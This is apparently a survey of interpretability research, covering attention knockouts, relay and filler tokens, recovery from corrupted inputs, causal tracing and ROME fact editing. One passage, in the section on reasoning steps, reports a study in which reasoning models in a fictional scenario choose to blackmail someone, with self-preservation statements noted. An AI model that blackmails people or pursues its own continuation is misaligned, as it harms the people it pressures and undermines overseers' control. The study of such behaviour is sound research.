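| Edges cut from the answer position to | Question last (0.588 intact) | Question first (0.576 intact) |
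|---|---|---|
| Question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| Random text | −0.008 | +0.004 |

Reversing the order of the two reverses the pattern. The answer position depends on whichever comes last, and cutting its direct edges to the other has no measurable effect. The two significant drops are unlikely to be general side effects of redistributing attention, since blocking random text had almost no effect.

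The fall from 0.588 to 0.532 should be compared with guessing, because these are yes/no questions. On the full benchmark, another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell back on answering "Yes" when the question came first and got 50.3 percent of the pairs right. If chance in the sample is also about 0.5, the intact Qwen model was only 0.088 above it, and the knockout removed 0.056 of that margin, or roughly 64 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.020 to 0.096, so the true loss could be anywhere from less than a quarter of the margin to all of it.

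With the question first, blocking the image reduced accuracy to 0.480, no better than chance. The sample was also harder than the benchmark as a whole, where the same model answers 79 percent of pairs correctly in the question-last order. Repeating the knockout on questions the model handles better would show more clearly how much accuracy survives.

The zero change in the table is better evidence of a detour than the small drop. With the question last, the answer position could not attend to the image in any layer, yet accuracy stayed at 0.588. If the model needs the image to beat guessing, information about the image must have reached the answer position through other positions. The question tokens provide a two-step route, since they come after the image and can attend to it, and the answer position can attend to them.

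Blocking attention from the answer position to the question also leaves an indirect route open. Punctuation marks and an instruction to answer yes or no come between the question and the answer. Because the knockout affects only the answer position, these tokens can still attend to the question in every layer, and the answer position can attend to them. Abhinandan and colleagues say accuracy fell only partway because of this route.

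When the question comes first, the image tokens can relay information about it to later positions. The researchers demonstrated the first step, in which this information reaches the image tokens, by asking two different questions about one picture. With the question last, the image tokens' internal states were identical for both questions because those tokens cannot attend to later ones. With the question first, the similarity between the two sets of states fell from 1 to 0.825 by the final layer. However, most of the change was common to both questions, and only about 5 percent was specific to the question asked.

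When the question comes first, little of it reaches the answer through the direct edge. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question is barely read, but accuracy was still 0.580 with that edge cut. Answering better than chance (0.5) should require some knowledge of the question, which the image tokens had presumably passed on.

This indirect route works much less well than direct access. When the researchers repeated the question after the image, accuracy on the groups rose from 27.0 to 35.0 percent, which removes almost all of the disadvantage. The image tokens cannot attend to the second copy, so their internal states were unchanged. The gain must have come from positions after the image being able to attend to that copy. Adding up to 120 meaningless tokens did not help.

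Abhinandan and colleagues also tried to close the two-step route by cutting off both the answer position and the tokens after the question from the image. With the question first, this lowered accuracy by 0.204. Starting from 0.576, that would leave 0.372, far below chance. Losing information should reduce accuracy only to chance, so either the sample is unbalanced or the broader block pushed the model towards wrong answers. The researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence.

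### Distracting images

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blocks something harmful, which avoids the problem of telling lost information from general damage. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image, then added as many as five irrelevant images. On a test of size comparisons, the share of questions the model answered correctly under every ordering of the options fell from 70.7 to 36.4 percent.

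Most of the accuracy loss came from the content of the extra images. Across three models and five benchmarks, five distracting images lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image was relevant recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost.

The researchers then took 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly with one image but wrongly with five distractors, and blocked edges from various positions to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 of 28. They also applied each block to 4,118 questions that the model got right in both conditions, to see how many answers became wrong.

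| Positions that can no longer read the distractors | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 56% | 5% |
| All text positions | 47% | 5% |
| The answer position only | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the answer position's own edges to the distracting content repaired almost none of the answers, but extending the block to all the text tokens repaired nearly half. Most of the harmful information must therefore have travelled through other text positions. These repairs are easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy, because a knockout that merely disrupted the model would seldom produce a correct answer, especially under every ordering of the options.

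The attention weights are consistent with this route. On average, the answer position directed more than 90 percent of its attention to text, and its attention to the question peaked at 46 percent in layer 14, one of the blocked layers. Blocking the text tokens only in layers 18 to 27 corrected just 5 to 13 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, presumably because those tokens had already absorbed the distracting content. Blocking them in all 28 layers corrected 57 percent, only ten percentage points more than blocking them in the nine middle layers.

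Preventing image tokens from attending to anything before them was much less useful. It corrected 10 percent of the wrong answers but spoiled 57 percent of the right ones. Text tokens could still attend to every image, so the block left the main route open while disrupting much of the model's normal processing.

Huynh and colleagues recount a 2025 finding by Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel that a vision-language model could still describe an image when the words it generated could not attend to the image tokens. The tokens of the user's request had stored general information about the image. Fine details required direct access to the image tokens, so the request tokens, too, passed on only part of the information.

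### Filler tokens as relay positions

A relay position does not need to contain a meaningful word. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed strings of dots or counting sequences between a question and the model's answer. The questions required an intermediate result, for example "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 54 to about 72 percent on questions of this kind, and from 31 to 61 percent on systems of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the filler positions must attend to the question to be useful.

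The filler dots also changed where the answer position attended. Without them, its attention to the question peaked at 15.8 percent, in layer 40. With them, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent, while 13 to 18 percent went to the dots. In the middle layers, between 5 and 12 percent of the dots' own attention went to the question.

Attention weights alone do not show that the model uses what the dots contain, so Brauer and colleagues replaced the dots' contents. A language model stores the keys and values of the positions it has processed for later positions to read. The researchers took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact to recall, and copied only the dots' stored keys and values from one question into the run on the other.

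With 100 dots, the answer to the first question moved from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate outputs, and it became the actual output in 13 percent of cases. On pairs of equation problems, the corresponding answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15 and became the output in 6 percent of cases.

Different dots carried different results. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, the researchers used 50 dots and identified the 12 filler positions where they could most often decode the first fact. Copying only these 12 produced 93 percent of the rank improvement from copying all the filler positions. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

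The experiment shows that the filler dots contain question-specific information that influences the answer. It does not show that the model depends on this route, since nobody cut the edges to or from the dots. The model could still attend to the original question throughout, and DeepSeek V3 gets more than half of the single-fact questions right without any filler. That may be why copying the dots often raised the other answer's rank but seldom made it rank first.

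### Direct use of an edge and total access to the information

A knockout at the answer position measures how much the model gains from reading certain tokens directly in the blocked layers while every other route stays open, not its total access to the information in those tokens. In the experiment with distracting images, blocking the direct edges from the distractors to the answer position corrected 3 percent of the wrong answers, while blocking all edges from the distractors in the same layers corrected 56 percent, so testing only the direct edges could have made the distractors seem almost irrelevant.

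Measuring total access to the source requires a wider intervention that stops every later position from reading it in any layer. Comparing the result with a knockout of the direct edges alone shows how much the relay positions compensate for losing those edges. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this would mean blocking attention to the question from every position after it. If accuracy then fell to chance, the relay positions would account for the 0.032 that seemed to remain after the direct knockout. If accuracy stayed at 0.532, the model would be getting those answers right without information from the question.

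A large drop in performance also needs checking, because blocking some tokens shifts attention to others, which can lower performance even when the blocked tokens supplied nothing useful. Blocking an equal amount of unrelated text, as Abhinandan and colleagues did, gives an estimate of this side effect. Geva and colleagues left the first position open, which removes a particularly large source of the effect.

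Even completely isolating the blocked tokens removes only the information the model would have taken from them. The model may still be able to work out the answer from the rest of the prompt.

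## Working out missing information from the rest of the input

Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about a hidden fact remains once the rest of the text is known. Let Z be an attribute, such as a person's gender, and let C be the remaining text. For one particular text c, the uncertainty in bits is

H(Z given c) = −sum over values z of p(z | c) × log2 p(z | c)

The conditional entropy H(Z given C), or H for short, is the average uncertainty in bits about the hidden information Z once the remaining text C is known. H is 0 when C always determines Z, and 1 when C always leaves two equally likely values. The best possible guess from C is wrong in at most a fraction H/2 of cases. If H is near zero, Z can therefore almost always be worked out from C, even when the words that state it are hidden.

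Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, hid characters' names in short passages from novels. In a passage from *Things Fall Apart*, the hidden character goes to the farm with "his family". In one from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator is annoyed with a hidden person for not supplying a biography of a man she has to interview. With invented but plausible probabilities, the uncertainty is as follows:

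| What the reader wants to know | Chances given the remaining text | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, "his family" | 99 to 1 | 0.08 bits |
| Gender, missing biography | 50 to 50 | 1 bit |
| Name, either passage | 1,000 equally likely names | 10 bits |

Hiding the name removes the name in both passages, but it removes the gender only in the second.

The hidden words can't contribute more unique information about Z than H(Z given C). *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes an importance score based on this principle. It gives zero to any part of the input that adds nothing to the rest. Such a score can mislead in the same way as ablating one head at a time. In the prompt about Paul's move, "Lyon" and "France" would each score close to zero, although removing both would leave no clue to the language.

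Ordinary text is highly redundant. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) recounts Shannon's estimate that a letter of printed English conveys about 1 bit, compared with the 4.8 bits it could carry. But this is an average for predicting letters, so we can't infer from it whether a particular fact is recoverable.

Biographies are an intermediate case. *Bias in Bios* (2019) describes deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from them, but according to *TaCo* (2023), occupation alone predicts gender in this dataset with 62 percent accuracy. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained models to predict occupations from original or scrubbed biographies, then trained probes to predict gender from the models' representations. Without the representations, recording each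 person's gender takes 1 bit. The representations reduced this by a factor of 4.12 for original biographies and 1.70 for scrubbed ones, or to about 0.24 and 0.59 bits per person. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so occupation alone can't explain the gender information that remained after scrubbing.

Privacy researchers face the same problem when they anonymize text. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that deleting a city's name does little to hide the city if the text still mentions its landmarks. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) therefore recommends judging anonymization by whether an adversary can re-identify people.

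### Number sequences with wrong entries

Low conditional entropy means the answer can be worked out, but a given model may still fail to do so. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck tested this with two small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. They trained the models only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 46, 47, 49, 52, to predict the next number. In new sequences, they replaced 10 to 90 percent of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, always leaving the last number intact.

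If the step is constant, two intact numbers and their positions determine the whole sequence. When 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 becomes 2, 0, 6, 0, 10, the next number is still 12, as long as the reader recognizes the zeros as errors. The larger model, with ten layers, was 95 percent accurate with a tenth of the numbers set to zero, 67 percent with three tenths and 23 percent with half, although the intact numbers were still enough to find the answer.

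Further training confirmed that the model had not been using all the information left in the corrupted sequences. Its accuracy originally fell to 50 percent at 40 percent corruption. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned it on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy did not fall that far until 90 percent corruption, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. A drop in performance after hiding part of an input therefore does not show that the rest lacked the information.

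A correct answer also doesn't show that the model reconstructed the missing numbers. The model could find the step from any intact stretch, add it to the last number and ignore the zeros.

### How the effect of the damage moves

Garg and Beck used activation patching to see where the corruption mattered. They patched clean activations into either the corrupted or the intact positions and measured the average change per position in the correct answer's logit.

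In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and patching corrupted ones had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from patching the last position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions in ordinary English.

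The researchers interpret this as a repair process that starts at the damaged positions and gathers its results at the answer position. However, much of the pattern would appear without any repair. The input differs from the clean run only at the corrupted positions, and only the last position matters for the output, so any influence of the corruption has to travel from one to the other, even when the answer is wrong. Comparing the route in successful and failed cases would better test the repair interpretation.

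To look for heads that the recovery depends on, they ran the even-attention test described earlier on 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time, and averaged the accuracy over the ten layers:

| Numbers set to zero | No heads ablated | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

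Under light corruption, no single layer was essential, although the first row reports only an average over ten layers. If ablating one layer had reduced accuracy to zero, that average could not have exceeded 90 percent. But each ablation left the other nine layers working normally, so several layers may be able to do the same job.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) searched for components that specialize in repairing typos. They asked Gemma 2 models to name a word from its definition, with a stray character inserted in one important word. They switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on definitions with a typo fell from 86 to 73 percent, but accuracy on clean definitions fell from 100 to 84 percent. In the two larger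 models, accuracy also fell at least as much on clean definitions as on those with typos. These neurons therefore seem to help with reading in general. The search for specialized heads was even less successful, since removing random heads did more damage than removing the selected ones in both larger models.

### When recovery fails

Garg and Beck gave the five language models multiple-choice questions and questions about a short passage. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", shuffled the letters inside them, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most damage, shuffling letters did less, and inserting sentences did the least. One would expect this order from conditional entropy, because deletion and replacement remove words, shuffling keeps every letter, and inserting sentences removes nothing.

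In the number model, the last position's state stayed close to its clean version when the model recovered, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). When the model failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. This difference explains little, because a state that produces the same answer will usually resemble the original.

In a second, more informative measurement, the researchers moved the state at the last position in steps from its clean value towards its corrupted value, and used the logit's slope at the clean value to predict how the logit would change. The prediction worked well for small steps, but over the full distance its error was about eight times as large in failed cases as in successful ones. Corruption that makes the model fail therefore tends to push it out of the range where its response is roughly proportional to the damage.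 Fine-tuning on corrupted sequences reduced this error and made the model more robust, but the experiment doesn't show that one change caused the other.

In the language models, a probe on the first layer's state predicted failure with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78. The test combined lightly and heavily corrupted prompts, so the probe may have partly detected how corrupted a prompt was.

### Recovering, guessing and remembering

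A correct answer to a damaged question can also come from a guess or from memory. Garg and Beck never altered the answer choices or the words that the model had to copy from the passages. One of their questions asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. The choices are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion, so "dry palms" stands out even without the question.

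Language models can use clues in the rest of the input to make up for missing information. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer choices from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The researchers also gave the models the questions with blank or identical choices, so only a model that had memorized the test could reliably pick the right letter. They found no strong evidence of memorization.

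In some of these successes, the model works out the missing question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent of questions from the science benchmark ARC correctly from the choices alone. They also read the written reasoning of three other models. When one of these models tried to infer the missing question, its version matched the original in 83 percent of the cases it answered correctly and 9 percent of those it got wrong. The proper baseline for a damaged question is therefore the model's accuracy with the question removed entirely, which can be far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices.

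A model can use memorized text to fill in information missing from its input. GPT-4 named the hidden character correctly in both of the passages above, although neither contains enough information to identify the character. On passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, it was right 98 percent of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right, and always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized many of the books. However, a correct name is not always evidence of memorization. *ANIMASK* (2026) used the same test to screen stories for memorization and reports that some of the apparent hits were names that are easy to guess.

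Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, controlled for both guessing and memory. They scrambled the letters of words in news reports and asked questions about them, using news recent enough that the models were unlikely to have memorized it. For comparison, they replaced the letters with random ones, which left the model little to read. They then calculated

relative performance = (scrambled − random) / (original − random)

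where each term is the accuracy with that version of the report. If accuracy is 90 percent with the original, 80 percent with scrambled letters and 40 percent with random letters, the result is 40/50, or 80 percent. GPT-4 scored 87.8 percent with every word scrambled. The researchers also asked for the original sentences, and GPT-4 removed more than 95 percent of the errors. This is direct evidence of recovering the lost item, although scrambling leaves all the letters in place and is much milder than deletion.

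If the attribute has a common default value, the experimenter also needs to test the less common one. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) reports ablating heads that read gender cues in translation models. The models shifted towards masculine forms where the context called for feminine ones, but their output barely changed where the context called for masculine ones. Someone who tested only masculine examples might have concluded that the models had recovered the gender from elsewhere, when they had probably fallen back on a default. *ProText* (2026) describes a similar tendency to use masculine pronouns when a text leaves gender open.

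### Removed steps that return in written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also restore missing information by writing it again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four such models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. They removed a sentence from the reasoning and let the model continue, but the same idea often reappeared later. They therefore repeated the removal until the idea stopped reappearing, and measured its effect only in runs where it was completely absent.

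When the researchers removed a sentence only once, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When they excluded runs in which the removed idea came back, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation were easy to eliminate and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail.

A model can still answer correctly even if a blocked idea doesn't reappear. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an intervention on a single important step, models could often still reach the right answer by using the other steps.

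### From damaged inputs to blocked pathways

Garg and Beck call recovery from damaged input and self-repair after internal ablation "related but distinct." Damaging the input changes the text but leaves the network intact, while ablation changes part of the network itself. Their experiments damaged the input, so they show that models can use the remaining text, but not whether models do so when an experimenter blocks an attention edge.

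*Resample the Answer* (2026) describes an intervention on a model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a proposed answer and a separate reasoning state. The experimenters replaced the reasoning state with random vectors but kept the puzzle and the proposed answer. One step later, the reasoning state's cosine similarity to its undisturbed version had risen from about 0 to 0.829, as one would expect if the model had reconstructed it from the puzzle and proposed answer. But this model runs the same network many times. In an ordinary transformer, a token passes through each layer only once, so only later layers and later positions can reconstruct the missing information.

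In an ordinary transformer, an experimenter could combine both kinds of intervention on the prompt about Paul's move by blocking every edge from "Lyon" to later positions and changing "France" to "Spain". If the prediction then changes from "French" to "Spanish", the model is working out the language from the country. A default guess or a memory of Lyon could not explain the change.

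## Causal tracing and the attempt to edit facts where it points

Causal tracing also starts by damaging the input, but the experimenter then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model stores facts. They then edited facts at the location it identified and took their success as evidence that the facts were stored there. In later experiments, the same kind of editing also worked in many other places.

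### Three runs on one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the answer should be "Seattle". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt three times:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every internal state.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact.
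- In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites one state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. Everything after it runs normally.

With P for the probability of the right answer, the two quantities of interest are

total effect of the noise = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

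To see which components were responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention layers recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at this token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring states from higher layers helped about as much as before. The lowest-layer states therefore seem to identify the subject, and the middle MLP layers seem to add information about it. They proposed that these MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

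### Why a restored state need not be necessary

Causal tracing copies states from a clean run into a corrupted one, so a large indirect effect shows that a state can be enough to recover the answer, not that the intact model depends on it. Suppose MLP layers 14 and 18 both write "Seattle" and either output is enough to produce the answer. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but ablating either one in the intact model doesn't change the answer. If the answer requires both outputs, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, even though ablating either one in the intact model removes the answer.

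The negligible effects of single layers in GPT-2 XL suggest that many layers each contribute part of the information. The state in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have written at that position, so its large effect does not show that layer 15 supplied the information. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

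Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The layer's internal activation at the last subject token is a key, k, and W turns it into an output, Wk, that contains facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes W so that the same key gives a new output, v:

new W = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), with u = C⁻¹k

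The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how a key's entries vary together. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to uᵀq, so the edit hardly affects subjects whose keys make this product close to zero.

The key is averaged over several texts that end with the subject. ROME optimizes v, the output at this position, to make the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible. ROME needs only a place from which it can steer the later layers, so it never has to find or read the stored fact about Seattle.

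Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from Counterfact. Afterwards, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on practically all of the edited prompts and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Across the tokens and layers the researchers tried, edits generalized best at the last subject token, peaking at layer 18, close to the site that tracing had identified.

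### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit. They used 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J completes correctly. Many had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing this model.

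The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success with

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

A score of 1 means the edit raised the probability as far as possible. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returned when five neighbouring MLP layers were restored, using whichever token gave the largest effect.

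If editing works best where a fact is stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, they had a correlation of −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in editing success each factor explained, both for the original prompt and for paraphrases:

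| Used to predict success | Original prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer therefore mostly separates the last layer from the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. The scores on paraphrases are a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of their variance unexplained. Even there, adding the tracing effect explained only another 2.4 percent of the variance.

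To check whether the mismatch arose because facts are spread over so many layers that every edit reaches part of them, the researchers repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 percent to the explained variance in editing success. The researchers also replaced tracing with zero ablation of MLP outputs at the subject tokens, which tests whether the intact model depends on those outputs. How much damage the ablation did also failed to predict editing success, so the mismatch is not due only to tracing being a test of sufficiency rather than necessity.

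### Changing the editing task

Replacing a fact with a false one differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight can change. The last column gives the share of the variance in rewrite scores that tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer explained, for the method where that share was largest.

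| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2% |

Fact forcing is the editing task most like tracing, since the goal of both is to recover the true answer from a noisy subject. It showed the strongest relationship between tracing results and editing success, but only with fine-tuning. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The erasure result is more surprising, because one would expect a fact's location to matter most when removing it.

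Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find where a model's internal states carry information about a fact, while editing depends on where a change to the weights best alters the model's output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others, and summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

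They also object to this hypothesis because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that rearranging layers does great damage, while Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that rearranging them does little. The damage probably depends on how far the layers move. In the GPT-2 Medium experiments described earlier, swapping neighbouring layers beyond the first two changed little.

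### Good layers for a model and good layers for a fact

Choosing an editing layer for a whole model is easier than choosing one for each fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On Counterfact, using the best single layer for all facts was at most 1.3 percentage points less accurate than using the best layer for each fact. On a dataset of longer biographical texts, the gap reached 7.6 points.

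Datta and colleagues also chose layers by comparing the gradients for the old and new answers. These layers mostly gave better overall results than layers chosen by tracing, which did better than random ones. Tracing therefore gives some guidance about a model as a whole, but little about individual facts.

Editing a random layer was often enough to change the answer to the original question. On one dataset, these edits reached an average accuracy of between 82 and 96 percent in the three models. The difference was larger on paraphrases, where edits to GPT-2 XL reached 59 percent at random layers and 82 percent at the layer chosen by gradients. Changing the answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a layer is a good place to edit, and even weaker evidence that the model stores the fact there.

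### How an edit can work where no fact is stored

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more specific explanation of why editing succeeds in so many layers. It shows that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing an activation along a single direction, and that such a change can activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

Consider an activation with two numbers, x and y. Suppose x is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for a landmark in Rome, but no later layer reads x. Later layers do read y, but y is 0 for both landmarks. Neither number helps the model choose between Paris and Rome. An experimenter now patches only the diagonal direction, in which x and y change together:

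| Activation | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, intact | 1 | 0 |
| Landmark in Rome, intact | −1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, diagonal patched from Rome | 0 | −1 |
| Eiffel Tower, whole activation patched from Rome | −1 | 0 |

The diagonal patch turns a difference that later layers don't use into one that they do, so it can change the answer. Patching the whole activation leaves y at 0, so the answer stays the same. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the same pattern in a language model. Patches along one direction made the model much more likely to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the experimenters patched the whole MLP activation or removed the part of the direction that later layers don't use. The paper predicts that such directions exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

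A model can also process an edited fact differently from the original. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They converted the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In the original model, "South" reached first place only at layer 42, but after the edit "Germany" was first by layer 24. This single example suggests that the edit did not simply replace the old fact in the process that normally recalls it.

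The original fact may also survive an edit that changes the model's answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xie and colleagues that adversarial prompts can make edited models return to their original knowledge. The paper attributes the success of different edits to a shared mechanism that suppresses the original fact during normal recall.

### The best edit at a random place

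A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have chosen the right place but the wrong change. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore compare places by the best edit available at each. They study truthfulness rather than a single fact, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

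An earlier method, inference-time intervention, chooses the 16 heads where a probe can best distinguish truthful answers from false ones, then shifts each head's output in the direction that separates the two. Wang and Veitch found that this worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This difference may not mean that the chosen heads are special, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the shifts, so it may simply calculate poor shifts for the other heads.

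They define an optimal edit as the one that makes the model most truthful while keeping its answers informative. To approximate it, they trained the edit on pairs of truthful and false answers with the loss

loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

m = log[p(truthful) / p₀(truthful)] − log[p(false) / p₀(false)]

Here p is the probability of an answer under the edited model and p₀ is its probability under the original. m starts at 0, and training raises it towards a target set by τ. This makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one without the preference growing indefinitely. Applying this training to all the heads gave the best result the researchers could expect from any local edit.

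Optimal edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training all the heads. Edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, though the same random heads had done badly with the earlier method. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result from the whole model, although probes did poorly on all five.

These edits were less local than "a single head" suggests. Each one added

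(a · o) W b

to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are vectors that training can adjust. The researchers restricted b to the chosen head, so the edit could write only through that head. They did not restrict a, so the strength of the edit could depend on all the heads in the layer. The experiment shows that many places can serve as an effective point of control, but not that each of the five heads contains enough information to control truthfulness by itself.

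Wang and Veitch distinguish several meanings of localization. A successful edit trivially shows that someone can change the behaviour from that place. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the stronger claim that those heads are unique or at least necessary. Their single counterexample is enough to show that the stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one, but it doesn't show how often localized edits mislead, or that factual recall is as widely distributed as truthfulness seems to be.

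### Models in which tracing points to attention

The traced site also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 facts for each. At the last subject token, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it.

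The researchers then restored a clean state but held selected attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values. For each model, they chose the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it disappeared:

| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

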